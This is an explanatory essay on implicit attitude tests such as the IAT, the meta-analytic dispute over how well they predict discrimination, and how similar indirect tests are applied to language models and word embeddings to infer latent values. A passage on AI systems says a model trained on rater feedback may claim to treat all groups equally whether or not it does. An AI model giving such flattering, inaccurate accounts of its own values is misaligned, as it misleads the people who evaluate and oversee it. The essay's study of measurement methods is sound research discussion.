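# Lessons from the dispute over implicit attitude measures for inferring the values of AI systems

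## What is an implicit attitude measure, and what is its counterpart in tests of AI systems?

An implicit attitude measure is a psychological test used to infer what people like or dislike from how they perform a task, without asking them. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a sorting task in which researchers infer the strength of mental associations from differences in response speed. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced it in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (1998). Ratliff and Smith report in *The Implicit Association Test* (2024) that visitors to Project Implicit, a non-profit website where anyone can take the test, had completed more than forty million IATs by late 2023. Psychologists still disagree about what the scores mean and how well they predict behavior.

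Researchers now give similar tests to AI systems, mainly large language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and companies then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers can ask a model what it favours, but there are reasons to doubt its answer, and an indirect test avoids the need to ask. Psychologists turned to indirect tests decades earlier, for some of the same reasons.

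Psychologists disagree about what "implicit" means. Some apply it to mental processes and mean "automatic" or "unconscious". Others apply it to tests and mean only "indirect". Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, recommend the second sense, because researchers can easily agree on whether a test is indirect but find it much harder to agree on how automatic the process behind a response is. The second sense also applies easily to AI systems, since researchers can build an indirect test of a language model without settling the much harder question of whether the model has anything that deserves to be called unconscious.

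### Why psychologists stopped relying on questions

The tests grew out of a puzzle about race in the United States. By the 1980s, White Americans expressed far less hostility towards Black Americans in surveys than they once had, but wide racial gaps in housing, employment and health care remained (Morehouse and Banaji, 2024, *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, *Dædalus*). One possible explanation was that the surveys missed something.

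Morehouse and Banaji give several reasons to distrust self-report, meaning what people say about their own attitudes when asked. People can hide unpopular views. They also like to think well of themselves, so their answers may flatter them even when nobody is watching. And much research suggested that people have poor access to their own mental processes, so even an honest person might be unable to answer correctly. Morehouse and Banaji put most weight on this last problem, which anonymity and promises of confidentiality cannot fix. Psychologists therefore borrowed from mental chronometry, which studies the mind by timing mental operations.

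### The IAT, block by block

A participant in a race Implicit Association Test (IAT) sits at a keyboard with one finger on the E key and another on the I key, and starts with two easy sorting tasks. In Block 1, first names appear one at a time in the middle of the screen. The participant presses E for names common among White Americans (Heather, Katie) and I for names common among Black Americans (Latonya, Tashika). In Block 2, words replace the names, and the participant presses E for pleasant words such as "lucky" and "honor" and I for unpleasant words such as "poison" and "grief".

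Blocks 3 and 4 then alternate names and words, with each key used for one category of names and one category of words. Block 5 returns to names alone, with the sides swapped, so the participant has to unlearn the earlier rule. Blocks 6 and 7 mix names and words again under the new arrangement. The trial counts below are the standard ones that Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues give, and they total 190.

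| Block | Trials | E key | I key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | White names | Black names |
| 2 | 20 | Pleasant words | Unpleasant words |
| 3 | 20 | White names, pleasant words | Black names, unpleasant words |
| 4 | 40 | White names, pleasant words | Black names, unpleasant words |
| 5 | 30 | Black names | White names |
| 6 | 20 | Black names, pleasant words | White names, unpleasant words |
| 7 | 40 | Black names, pleasant words | White names, unpleasant words |

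After a mistake, the participant has to press the correct key before the next item appears. The clock keeps running until then, so errors lengthen the response time. Half of the participants usually do the two pairings in the opposite order, because people tend to be faster at whichever pairing they practise first. Block 5 has 30 trials instead of the earlier 20 because the extra practice usually keeps this advantage small.

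No one asks participants their opinion of Black or White Americans. The test's inventors illustrated the reasoning behind it with a thought experiment. Saying "hello" to male faces and male names and "goodbye" to female faces and female names is easy, but saying "hello" to male faces and female names is hard, because that rule separates faces and names that the speaker already links. If someone sorts faster when White names and pleasant words share a key than when Black names and pleasant words do, the psychologist infers that the person links White with pleasant more strongly than Black with pleasant.

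### From response times to a D score

The first IAT studies compared average times, after a logarithmic transformation to tame very slow responses. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, replaced that method with the D score, which researchers still use. The scorer throws out Blocks 1, 2 and 5, deletes any response slower than ten seconds, and drops participants who answered more than a tenth of the trials in under 300 milliseconds, since they were probably hitting keys at random. What remains is a difference in average speed, divided by how much the participant's times vary:

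D = (mean time for one pairing − mean time for the other) ÷ standard deviation of the times

Suppose a participant averages 700 milliseconds when White names share a key with pleasant words and 850 when Black names do, and the standard deviation across all those trials is 300 milliseconds. Then D = (850 − 700) ÷ 300 = 0.50. The scorer calculates this quotient separately for the short blocks (3 and 6) and the long blocks (4 and 7), then averages the two results.

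The division corrects for slowness. A participant who takes twice as long on everything, averaging 1,400 and 1,700 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 600, has a raw gap of 300 milliseconds instead of 150 but the same D of 0.50. Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji checked this on thousands of tests from their public website. With the older scoring methods, slower people had more extreme scores, with average correlations between .16 and .30. With the D score, the correlation was nearly zero.

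People who try to reproduce a D score often use the wrong standard deviation. The 2003 paper calls it "pooled", but it is calculated from the trials of both pairings combined, so the gap between the two averages adds to it. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues therefore call it "inclusive". In the example above, the textbook pooled standard deviation would be about 290 milliseconds, giving a score of 0.52. The difference is small here but grows with the size of the gap. Using the inclusive standard deviation also keeps every D score between -2 and 2.

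A score of 0.50 counts as "medium" on the website, which told visitors that they had a "slight", "medium" or "strong" automatic preference, based on the conventional cut-offs for small, medium and large statistical effects (0.2, 0.5 and 0.8). The label depends on zero meaning no preference, which critics have disputed. Blanton and colleagues argued in 2015 that the neutral point on the race IAT is about half a standard deviation above zero, so the usual scoring counts far too many people as biased. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues answer with an analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 respondents. It tested a prediction about sets of three related IATs that should hold only if zero is neutral, and the data fitted the prediction almost exactly. This dispute over what zero means on a scale of response times suggests how indirectly the procedure measures attitudes.

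### Evaluative priming and affect misattribution

Evaluative priming is older than the IAT. A picture or word (the prime) appears briefly, a second word follows, and the participant judges as fast as possible whether the second word is good or bad. "Wedding" speeds up the judgement that "puppy" is good, because both are pleasant. *Variability in Automatic Activation as an Unobtrusive Measure of Racial Attitudes* (Fazio, Jackson and colleagues, 1995) used photographs of Black and White faces as primes. If a participant responds faster to bad words and slower to good words after Black faces than after White faces, the psychologist infers that the participant has a negative attitude toward Black people.

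The affect misattribution procedure does not use response times. Payne, Cheng and colleagues (2005), in *An inkblot for attitudes*, based it on people's tendency to mistake the source of a feeling. *Affect Misattribution Paradigm* (2007), which Keith Payne presented to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, describes a version in which a photograph appears for 75 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for 125 and a Chinese character for 100. The participant has to ignore the photograph and say whether the character is pleasant or unpleasant. Someone who cannot read Chinese has little basis for judging the character, so a slight liking or dislike for the photograph affects the answer. The score is the difference between how often "pleasant" follows one kind of photograph and how often it follows the other. Payne and colleagues reported that direct warnings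 to avoid bias had no effect on the results.

### What the early papers claimed

These tests became famous for the claims that they measure attitudes people cannot or will not report, and that they predict behaviour that self-reports do not.

The first IAT paper based its case for hidden attitudes on 26 White students, who were on average 179 milliseconds faster when White names shared a key with pleasant words than when Black names did. On a questionnaire, 19 of the 26 rated Black and White people equally or favoured Black people, yet all but one of those 19 showed a White preference on the IAT. The average correlation between the IAT and the questionnaires was only .14. Greenwald and colleagues took this as a sign that the test might reveal prejudice that people disavow, though they conceded that the students may just have known the White names better. Later claims were bolder. In a 2013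 book, Banaji and Greenwald called the IAT "the clearest window now available into a region of the mind" that questions cannot reach. *Invalid Claims about the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2020), a critical essay, quotes that line against them. For many years the Project Implicit website defined implicit attitudes as those that people are "unwilling or unable to report".

A gap between test and questionnaire could mean that people are unwilling to report an attitude they know they have, or unable to report it because they don't know they have it. It could also mean that the test measures something other than the attitude, or measures it badly. The inventors saw part of this problem. They wrote that the weak correlations gave no evidence that the IAT and the questionnaires measured the same thing, but didn't count against the test either, because nobody had expected the two to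 agree. That is a fair reply, but we still can't tell from the gap alone which explanation is right.

Fazio and colleagues reported that differences among White participants on their priming measure predicted other race-related judgements and behaviour. Dovidio, Kawakami and Gaertner (2002) drew on findings of this kind to propose that stated attitudes should guide people when they have the time and motivation to reflect, and that implicit attitudes should have more influence when people are rushed or the matter seems unimportant. In Fazio's data, for example, opinions about the verdict in the trial of Los Angeles police officers for beating Rodney King, a Black motorist, were associated with self-reported prejudice but not with the priming measure. This claim is easier to test than claims about hidden regions of the mind because it specifies the situations in which each kind of measure should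 predict better.

### Reliability, validity and the size of a correlation

Judging such claims requires a few terms from the theory of testing, and a bathroom scale that estimates body fat can illustrate all of them. The scale passes a weak current through the feet and infers the amount of fat from the electrical resistance. Like the IAT, it measures one thing to learn about another. Body fat is the construct, the unobserved property that the test is meant to assess.

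Reliability is the extent to which a measure gives the same score when nothing relevant has changed. If the scale shows 22% and then 31% a minute later, it is unreliable. Psychologists check reliability by testing the same people twice (test–retest reliability) or by comparing one part of a test with another (internal consistency). A reliable measure is not necessarily valid, since a scale can show 22% every morning when the true figure is different.

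There are several ways to check the validity of a body-fat scale. Convergent validity means that the scale agrees with other measures of fat, such as a hospital scan. Discriminant validity means that its readings are distinct from measures of something else, such as how much water the person drank at breakfast. A known-groups check compares groups expected to differ, so sumo wrestlers should score higher than marathon runners. If wet feet shift the reading, that part of the score is method variance, which comes from the procedure rather than the construct.

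Predictive validity is how strongly the scores correlate with a criterion, the outcome they should predict, such as later diabetes. Incremental validity, a stricter standard, is how much the scale improves the prediction beyond patients' own estimates of how fat they are. For the IAT, self-report corresponds to those estimates, and incremental validity would justify the trouble of an indirect test.

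Ratliff and Smith acknowledge that the IAT has little face validity, because nobody watching a person sort names and words would guess that the task was about attitudes. They argue that other evidence makes up for this, including differences between known groups. On Project Implicit, 73% of White participants but 41% of Black participants score in favour of White people. The evidence on convergent validity is harder to interpret. In the website data from the 2003 paper, the correlation between the IAT and self-report under the older scoring was .69 for the presidential candidates George W. Bush and Al Gore, .29 for race and .11 for age. Greenwald and colleagues treated a rise in these correlations as a sign of better scoring, because they held that the IAT and self-report share a component, much as height is a component of weight. In 1998, a low correlation had not counted as an objection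 to the test. The two positions are compatible, but together they leave it unclear what level of agreement would count against the test.

A correlation, written r, runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relationship) to +1 (a perfect one). Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. For r = .27, that share is .27 × .27 = .073, or about 7%. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), which statistically pooled 122 research reports, found an average correlation close to .27 for the IAT. If test scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, about 59 of 100 people with above-average test scores will also be above average on the behaviour, compared with 50 by chance. A difference of that size can matter across a large population, but it is of very little use for predicting what any one person will do.

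### Latent values and the tests for AI systems

Researchers studying AI usually look for something broader than an attitude towards a social group. They look for latent values, which are lasting tendencies to favour some outcomes over others. They infer these from indirect evidence and expect them to shape behaviour across situations, so one lopsided answer does not amount to a latent value. If a language model recommends a male candidate, saying that it values men over women implies that it will also favour men next week, with differently worded applications, and when it drafts references or sets salaries. Psychologists have long made the same leap from performance on the IAT to a lasting tendency. Ratliff and Smith write that implicit bias is most often understood as a hidden force in the mind that people "have". They contrast this with the psychologist Jan De Houwer's view that a biased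 IAT performance is just another instance of biased behaviour.

Three indirect methods are in use. The one that looks most like the IAT is a word-association test for language models. The researcher writes a prompt (the text the model receives) containing two names or groups and a list of words, and has the model assign each word to one of the two names or groups. The score reflects how lopsided the pairings are.

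Token probabilities come from one step before the written answer. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The researcher records these probabilities instead of the finished answer and compares, for example, the probability of "good" with that of "bad" after a sentence about some group. The probabilities can show a slight leaning that never appears in the written answer.

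A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property of a text from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it processes the text. To train one, a researcher collects activations for many texts whose property is already known, such as descriptions of outcomes that people rate as good or bad. The researcher then applies the probe to new cases and interprets its output as a sign of what the model represents or favours.

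A model's statements about its own values may be unreliable for two reasons. Companies train their models partly on ratings of answers, and raters reward answers that sound acceptable, so a model trained this way will probably say that it treats all groups equally, whether or not it does. Its statements about itself also draw on what people have written about AI systems, and may not match the computation behind its choices. Morehouse and Banaji's list includes similar problems with human self-report, since people want to give socially acceptable answers and have poor access to their own minds. The list also includes the wish to think well of oneself, which has no obvious equivalent in models. These problems do not show that a model's self-report is false or that the indirect test is valid.

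The human and machine versions differ most obviously in what the researcher records. The IAT measures response times, on the assumption that a strong association makes one pairing hard to perform quickly. A word-association prompt records which words the model chose. The model's response time depends largely on the hardware and the length of the text, so it cannot be used to measure associations as response times are in the IAT. Affect misattribution is more similar to the prompt because it also scores choices, but its participants see the photograph for less than a tenth of a second and are told to ignore it. A language model receives the names and the full list of words before it writes anything.

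## How well do implicit measures predict what people do?

Psychologists have compared IAT scores with many kinds of behaviour, including how far White students sit from a Black person and how Swedish managers treat job applicants. Most of the studies are small and their results conflict, so the debate has centred on meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, giving more weight to larger ones. The average correlation between IAT scores and behaviour has dropped with each major meta-analysis, from .27 in 2009 to .14 in 2013 and .10 in 2019. Much of the drop comes from differences in what the researchers chose to count.

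### Three meta-analyses

Greenwald and colleagues arrived at .27 by pooling 184 independent samples with a total of 14,900 participants. The samples covered nine areas, including race, politics, consumer choices and close relationships. They counted only correlations that there was some reason to expect, comparing attitude IATs with favourable or unfavourable behaviour towards a group, and stereotype IATs with judgements that fitted the stereotype. For example, one study used an IAT that measured how strongly people associate Black people with athletics rather than academic work. Greenwald and colleagues counted that IAT's correlation with judgements about a Black person's academic involvement, but not the correlation of a general race attitude IAT with the same judgements.

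Self-report predicted behaviour better than the IAT overall, with an average correlation of .36. But in the 32 samples on behaviour between Black and White people, the IAT averaged .24 and self-report .12. Greenwald and colleagues suggested that people adjust their answers on sensitive subjects to make a good impression, which would make self-report a weaker predictor. This result was the most direct support for the early claim that the IAT reveals prejudice that people will not admit to but still act on.

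Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) re-examined that claim in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*. They looked only at race and ethnicity but included any correlation between an IAT and something that "arguably measured some form of discrimination", whether or not anyone had expected the two to be related. They found 308 such correlations in 86 samples. The average correlation with these measures of discrimination was .14 for the IAT and .12 for self-report.

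The IAT correlated most strongly with brain activity (.42, from only eight samples), which Oswald and colleagues do not regard as behaviour. For judgements about other people, where they had the most data, the average correlation was .13. For small and mostly non-verbal behaviours, such as posture and displays of emotion, it was .07, with a confidence interval that included zero. This last result fits poorly with the theory that Dovidio and colleagues had proposed, in which implicit attitudes have most influence when people act without reflecting. On that theory, the IAT should predict posture in a conversation with a Black stranger better than it predicts most other behaviour.

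Oswald and colleagues also doubted that the IAT studies had tested self-report fairly. Two earlier meta-analyses of self-reported prejudice had found average correlations with behaviour of .24 and .26, about twice the average for the questionnaires in the IAT studies. If those questionnaires had done as well, the IAT would not have outperformed them in any of the nine areas.

The largest of the three meta-analyses is *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2019). Greenwald and Banaji worked on both this meta-analysis and the first one. It covered behaviour towards many social groups, including women, older people, gay people and people with mental illness. The team requested missing figures for 183 reports and received them for 134. Most of the analyses used 217 reports with 36,071 participants. The inclusion rules were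 lenient because the team wanted a conservative estimate, and they kept a study that used race bias to predict smoking. The average correlation between implicit measures and behaviour was .10.

| Meta-analysis | Behaviour covered | Participants | Average r, IAT | Average r, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and colleagues, 2009 | Nine areas, from race to consumer choices | 14,900 | .27 | .36 |
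| Oswald and colleagues, 2013 | Race and ethnicity | 5,433 | .14 | .12 |
| Kurdi and colleagues, 2019 | All social groups | 36,071 | .10 | .15 for attitudes, .08 for stereotypes |

Kurdi and colleagues thought any single average would mislead because the results varied so much. Their 90% prediction interval, the range in which the true correlation in a new study should fall nine times out of ten, ran from −.14 to .32. At the bottom of that range, people with more biased scores would discriminate slightly less than others. The interval covers many different IATs, groups and behaviours, so it does not mean that any one test's results vary this much. Still, a latent value should shape behaviour across situations, and a biased IAT score gives little idea of what someone will do in a situation that nobody has studied.

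Kurdi and colleagues also estimated how much the IAT and self-report each add to the other in predicting behavior, adjusting for measurement error. Among people with the same self-reported attitudes, an IAT score one standard deviation higher went with .14 of a standard deviation more discrimination. The corresponding figure for self-report was .11. The IAT therefore had incremental validity, and slightly more of it than self-report, although they call this result tentative. The adjustment requires knowing how internally consistent each test was, and only 20% of the studies had reported that for the IAT, so they had to estimate the rest.

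### Why the averages differ

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects*, compared the first two meta-analyses correlation by correlation to explain the gap between their results. The 100 correlations that appeared in identical form in both averaged .26. Another 103 appeared only in the 2013 meta-analysis and averaged .10. About half of those 103 did not meet the 2009 rules for inclusion, and that half averaged .03. Applying the 2009 rules to the 2013 data on Black–White race raised the average to .20, close to the original .24.

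Thirty-three of the disputed correlations concerned how participants treated White people, and they averaged −.02. Greenwald and colleagues point out that the original researchers had not expected an effect there and had left 20 of the 33 out of their reports, but they concede that this lack of expectation "has no strong theoretical basis". The race IAT compares reactions to two groups, so a high score can come from warmth towards White people as easily as from coldness towards Black people. Favouring one's own group can also contribute a lot to discrimination. If the IAT measures a preference for one group over the other, it should predict who treats White people especially well, but in these data it does not.

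Counting only the expected correlations is reasonable if the expectations came before the results. But researchers usually write their papers after seeing the results, and may present a correlation as the point of the study because it turned out to be strong. Kurdi and colleagues found an average correlation of .13 in studies that focused on the link between the IAT and behaviour, and .05 in studies that happened to include both measures. They note that the difference may arise because researchers who set out to find a link design better studies, or because researchers who found one chose to emphasise it. Researchers can rule out the second possibility by registering their hypotheses before they collect data.

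The meta-analysts also combined their correlations differently. When a study measured several behaviours, the 2009 team averaged the correlations into one per sample. In six samples they averaged ten or more. Oswald and colleagues objected that this hides differences between behaviours that the original researchers had wanted to compare. They used a newer method that keeps every correlation and allows for some coming from the same people. They also split some samples into subgroups. Greenwald and colleagues identified 14 correlations, averaging .14, that had become 38 averaging .07, partly because of this splitting. Splitting can lower correlations if, for example, men score higher than women on both the test and the behaviour, because calculating the correlation separately for men and women removes the part due to sex.

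The 2009 team also made plain mistakes. For example, they filed a study of Germans interacting with Turkish and German partners under Black–White relations. Oswald and colleagues list this and other errors in their supplement. Greenwald and colleagues replied that correcting every error on the list would change the averages far less than the inclusion rules did.

Both sides relied on weak studies. The median sample in the 2019 meta-analysis had 40 people, but a researcher needs 782 to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .10. Kurdi and colleagues wrote that many of the studies "should never have been undertaken". Publication bias, a common worry with small studies, does not seem to have inflated the average correlation, since the unpublished results averaged .15 and the published ones .09.

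### Can small correlations have large effects?

Critics judged the test by these averages. Oswald and colleagues called IATs "poor predictors", and the philosopher Edouard Machery, whom Fuller (2021) cites, described their predictive validity as "extremely low". In their 2015 paper, Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek agreed that the IAT is too weak and unreliable to identify individuals likely to discriminate. They argued that correlations of this size still matter, because a small bias can affect many people, or the same person many times.

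Greenwald and colleagues began with the share of variation in behavior that the IAT explains. Squaring the 2013 average correlation for race, .148, gives 2.2%. But if the true correlation varies between situations, squaring the average gives too low a figure. Suppose the correlation is zero in half of all situations and .30 in the other half. The average is .15, and its square is 2.25%, but the average of the squares is 4.5%. Greenwald and colleagues calculated 4.4% using the variation in correlations that Oswald and colleagues had reported. The arithmetic is correct, but the higher figure only helps someone who knows in advance which situations have the higher correlation.

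Their example of repeated bias uses a series of evaluations, such as school tests or performance reviews. Suppose that members of one group get through each evaluation 99% of the time, and members of another group 98% of the time. The correlation between group and outcome in any one evaluation is only .04. After 25 evaluations, the proportions who have never had a bad outcome are:

0.99²⁵ = 78% and 0.98²⁵ = 60%

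The gap has grown from one percentage point to more than 17.

For a bias that affects many people, they imagined giving a race IAT to the police officers of a large city. They took their figures from a 1999 report on New York, where police had stopped a larger share of the Black population than of the White population in the average precinct. The difference was 38.2%, with a standard deviation of 38.4 across 76 precincts. Now compare a force in which every officer scores one standard deviation above the average on the IAT with one in which every officer scores one below. If IAT scores correlate .148 with this kind of profiling, the two forces should differ by about:

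2 × 0.148 × 38.4 = 11.4 percentage points

Greenwald and colleagues put this at 9,976 stops a year, or 5.7% of the city's total. With the 2009 estimate of .236, the figure rises to 15,908.

Oswald and colleagues answered in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2015) that these exercises depend on "untested and arguably untenable assumptions". The police example relies on some. No officer had taken an IAT, so the correlation comes from other people, mostly in laboratories. The calculation also uses the standard deviation between precincts as the standard deviation between officers.

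The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objects on his blog, Replication Index, that the argument treats a correlation as if it were an effect. Greenwald and colleagues had compared the IAT with a trial of aspirin, in which a correlation of only .035 implied that regular small doses could prevent about 420,000 heart attacks among older American men over five years. But the aspirin trial was randomised, so the researchers knew that aspirin had made the difference, whereas police officers' IAT scores were not randomly assigned. If, for example, high scorers stop more Black drivers because they work in different neighbourhoods, lowering their scores will not reduce the number of stops.

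The comparison to discrimination law also confuses two different correlations. American courts can treat it as a sign of illegal discrimination if members of a protected group receive a benefit less than 80% as often as others. When the groups are equal in size and half of all applicants succeed, that threshold corresponds to success rates of 44.4% and 55.6%, or a correlation of .11. Greenwald and colleagues conclude that correlations as small as those in the meta-analyses can amount to serious discrimination. But the legal correlation is between an applicant's group and the outcome, while the meta-analyses report the correlation between a decision-maker's IAT score and behavior. If every manager in a company rejected Black applicants at the same high rate, discrimination would be severe but would not correlate with the managers' IAT scores.

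Kurdi and colleagues make the same substitution in a calculation about hiring. They suppose that an equally qualified man and woman compete for each of 5.7 million jobs, and that managers' implicit gender bias correlates .10 with their decisions. They conclude that men would get 3.36 million of the jobs and women 2.34 million. But that correlation is equally compatible with an even split, if the more biased managers hired more men and the less biased ones more women. Even if .10 were the correlation between being male and getting the job, the arithmetic used in the legal example would give men about 55% of the jobs, not the 59% that Kurdi and colleagues calculate.

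McConnell and Leibold (2001) linked race IAT scores to behaviour in interactions with Black and White people, and their study became a standard citation for the claim that the IAT predicts discrimination. Blanton and colleagues (2009), in *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence*, reanalysed the data and found that the behaviour looked more like a bias in favour of Black people. A correlation with the IAT in such data might mean only that people with high IAT scores favoured the Black person less than people with low scores did.

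Blanton and colleagues also reanalysed a 2005 study by Ziegert and Hanges. In both studies, adding IAT scores to the statistical model barely reduced its prediction errors. The results also changed when the team accounted for outliers or for disagreement between the people who had rated the behaviour, or set up the analysis in other reasonable ways. Two studies cannot settle what the whole literature shows, but people had used these two to support strong claims.

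### Matching the test to the behaviour

Asking people whether they like exercise is a poor way to predict who will be at the gym next Thursday evening. It works much better to ask whether they intend to be there. This is an example of the correspondence, or compatibility, principle. In Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen's version, a measure predicts a behaviour best when both involve the same action, target, context and time.

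Many IAT studies ignored the principle. Oswald and colleagues found studies that used questionnaires about participants' general feelings towards an ethnic group, or about the group's economic position, to predict whether they would judge a defendant guilty. Questions about whether members of the group tend to be criminals would have been a closer match. This mismatch may partly explain why self-report predicted behaviour weakly, but IATs were often just as poorly matched to the behaviour they were supposed to predict.

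Kurdi and colleagues had coders rate how closely each measure corresponded to the behaviour. From poorly matched to well matched pairs, the expected correlation rose from .09 to .17 for self-report and from .05 to .14 for the IAT. A coder who did not know the results then rated the studies again. The relationship between match and correlation held for self-report, but was no longer statistically significant for the IAT. The first coders may have rated the match as closer when they could see that the IAT had predicted the behaviour.

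There is better evidence that prediction depends on whose treatment is measured. The standard IAT compares two groups, and it predicts behaviour better when the behaviour also involves a comparison. In the 2019 data, the average correlation was .13 for differences in how people treated two groups, such as the gap between donations to a White and a Black student organisation. It was .09 for treatment of the stigmatised group alone and .05 for the other group alone. Oswald and colleagues had found the same order for race, with averages of .22, .15 and −.01.

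*A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) compared four tests using data from more than 100,000 people and 250 outcomes. The best predictor was the single-category IAT, which measures associations with one group instead of comparing two. Follow-up analyses suggested that the other tests predicted less well because they also measure associations with the non-stigmatised group. By contrast, Kurdi and colleagues had found that the standard IAT predicted better on average than its variants taken together. The two results may be compatible if many of the 250 outcomes concerned only the stigmatised group, since a single-category test would match those outcomes better.

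Kurdi and colleagues also looked separately at studies with the strongest designs. These studies focused on the link with behaviour, used a standard IAT or one close variant, used opposite attributes such as "fat" and "thin", measured behaviour as a comparison, and matched the test closely to the behaviour. Only 13 studies met all these conditions, and the correlation between test and behaviour averaged .37. In six studies that scored low on the same features, it averaged .02.

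A correlation of .37 would make the IAT a respectable predictor, and Kurdi and colleagues call the pattern perhaps their most significant discovery. But they chose these conditions because the same data had shown them to matter, so the selected studies were bound to show a high correlation. The confidence interval is also wide, from .18 to .54, because so few studies met the conditions. New studies designed to meet them would be a fairer test.

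The principle also makes latent values harder to find, in people or in AI systems, because the more closely a test has to match one behaviour to predict it, the less we can infer from its score about behaviour in other situations.

### Does behaviour change when the score changes?

IAT scores sometimes predict differences between places better than differences between people. Kurdi and colleagues describe work by Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, which drew attention to studies that average IAT scores by region. In US regions with higher average race bias, for example, police use more lethal force against Black people. Averaging over thousands of residents cancels out much of the error in individual scores, so we should expect higher correlations. The higher correlations may also mean that the scores reflect people's surroundings more than any lasting trait. But regions differ in many other ways,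 so these correlations cannot show that implicit bias causes the greater use of lethal force.

Experiments that try to change people's implicit scores test this more directly. Forscher, Lai and colleagues pooled 492 studies with more than 87,000 participants in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (2019). Implicit scores changed, but often by less than a third of a standard deviation. In the studies that also measured behaviour, changes in behaviour were generally trivial, and changes in implicit scores did not account for them.

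Most of these studies used one short session and tested for an immediate effect, and a brief exercise might shift a test score without changing the attitude behind it. Many measures of behaviour are also too noisy to detect a small change. So the experiments do not rule out that implicit attitudes influence behaviour, but they do undermine the police calculation, which assumes that a force with lower scores would make fewer biased stops.

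### A study designed with the critics

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together, so that neither side can easily dismiss the method afterwards. Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026) did this for the IAT and similar tests in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*. The team included Eric Uhlmann, who had worked on the 2009 meta-analysis, and Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who had worked on the 2013 one. Mitchell and Tetlock (2018) had written that "the implicit prejudice meme should be retired".

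The participants were 2,114 White Americans, more than fifty times the median sample in the 2019 meta-analysis. They took the standard IAT, a single-category IAT, an evaluative priming task and the affect misattribution procedure, and answered direct questions about their racial attitudes. The researchers then measured discrimination with several established laboratory tasks. According to Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025), one of these tested whether participants would trust a partner with money.

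Axt and colleagues analysed the results with structural equation models, which estimate what several measures have in common and set aside the error in each. Self-report explained about 45% of the variation in discrimination, and the indirect measures explained about 2.5% beyond that. When they repeated the analysis under many reasonable assumptions, the indirect measures still made a modest contribution.

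As correlations, 45% is about .67 and 2.5% is about .16. The first is far higher than the .12 that self-report averaged in the 2013 meta-analysis. Much of the increase probably comes from the method, because the 45% refers to a general tendency to discriminate that the model estimates from all the tasks together. Each task was a rather unreliable measure on its own, so a questionnaire would predict what someone does in any one of them much less well. The same is true of a single IAT score, as Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) points out.

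Axt and colleagues say that their results allow both an optimistic and a pessimistic reading. In support of the optimistic one, indirect measures predicted discrimination beyond self-report in a large sample, and some of the test's best-known critics co-authored the paper. There was also some evidence that the indirect measures predicted better among people with weaker executive function (the ability to control attention and impulses) or little motivation to control prejudice. This is roughly what Dovidio and colleagues' theory implies, since such people are less likely to override an automatic reaction. In a passage that Replication Index quotes, Axt and colleagues describe the results as potentially "encouraging for the predictive validity and utility of indirect measures".

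The pessimist can point out that asking people about their attitudes explained about eighteen times as much of the variation in behavior as four indirect tests added. Race was also the subject on which the 2009 meta-analysis had found that the IAT predicted behavior better than self-report, supposedly because people were unwilling to be honest about it. Replication Index argues that an effect of .16 is no larger than those found in the previous twenty years, and that laboratory tasks are only loosely related to what matters in hospitals, hiring and policing. It also disputes how the model separates implicit from explicit attitudes.

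The pessimistic reading is stronger on whether an indirect test is worth the trouble, at least for White Americans in a research study, though the optimistic reading is right that the test's contribution is not zero. Neither result covers settings where people have to answer for their decisions, and all of the collaborators agree that future work should look at organisations where they do. Managers have more reason than anonymous volunteers to give guarded answers on a questionnaire, which could make self-report less useful. They also have more reason to be careful about whom they hire, which could weaken the IAT's predictions too.

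## Do word-association tests predict what language models decide?

The first association tests for AI systems examined word embeddings, which most language software relied on before large language models. An embedding algorithm uses a large body of text to assign each word a vector, a fixed list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. Programmers then build applications on the vectors, such as filters for abusive messages. Embeddings cannot produce answers to questions, so researchers had no self-reports to compare with the test scores and could only check whether the scores predicted what the applications did.

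### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in 2017, with ten versions modelled on existing IATs, to show that vectors learned from ordinary text reproduce the human results. The test measures how close two words are by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A test for gender bias about jobs needs four lists: stereotypically male jobs, stereotypically female jobs, male words such as "he", and female words such as "she". Each job gets an association score:

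s = average cosine with the male words − average cosine with the female words

The result of the whole test is an effect size:

WEAT = (average s of male jobs − average s of female jobs) ÷ standard deviation of s across all jobs

Suppose s is 0.20 for "physician", 0.10 for "farmer", −0.10 for "nurse" and −0.20 for "secretary". The averages are 0.15 and −0.15, and the standard deviation of the four scores is 0.158, so the effect size is 0.30 ÷ 0.158 = 1.90. The formula has the same form as the D score and the same maximum of 2. Dividing all four scores by ten would still give 1.90, so a high WEAT score means the two sets of jobs are cleanly separated, even if the associations are weak.

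Other researchers soon used WEAT to judge whether a system built on an embedding would treat people unfairly, and whether an attempt to remove bias had worked. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, call this change of purpose "a somewhat muddy logical journey". They counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its extension to whole sentences, but knew of none that had checked whether a lower score meant a less biased application.

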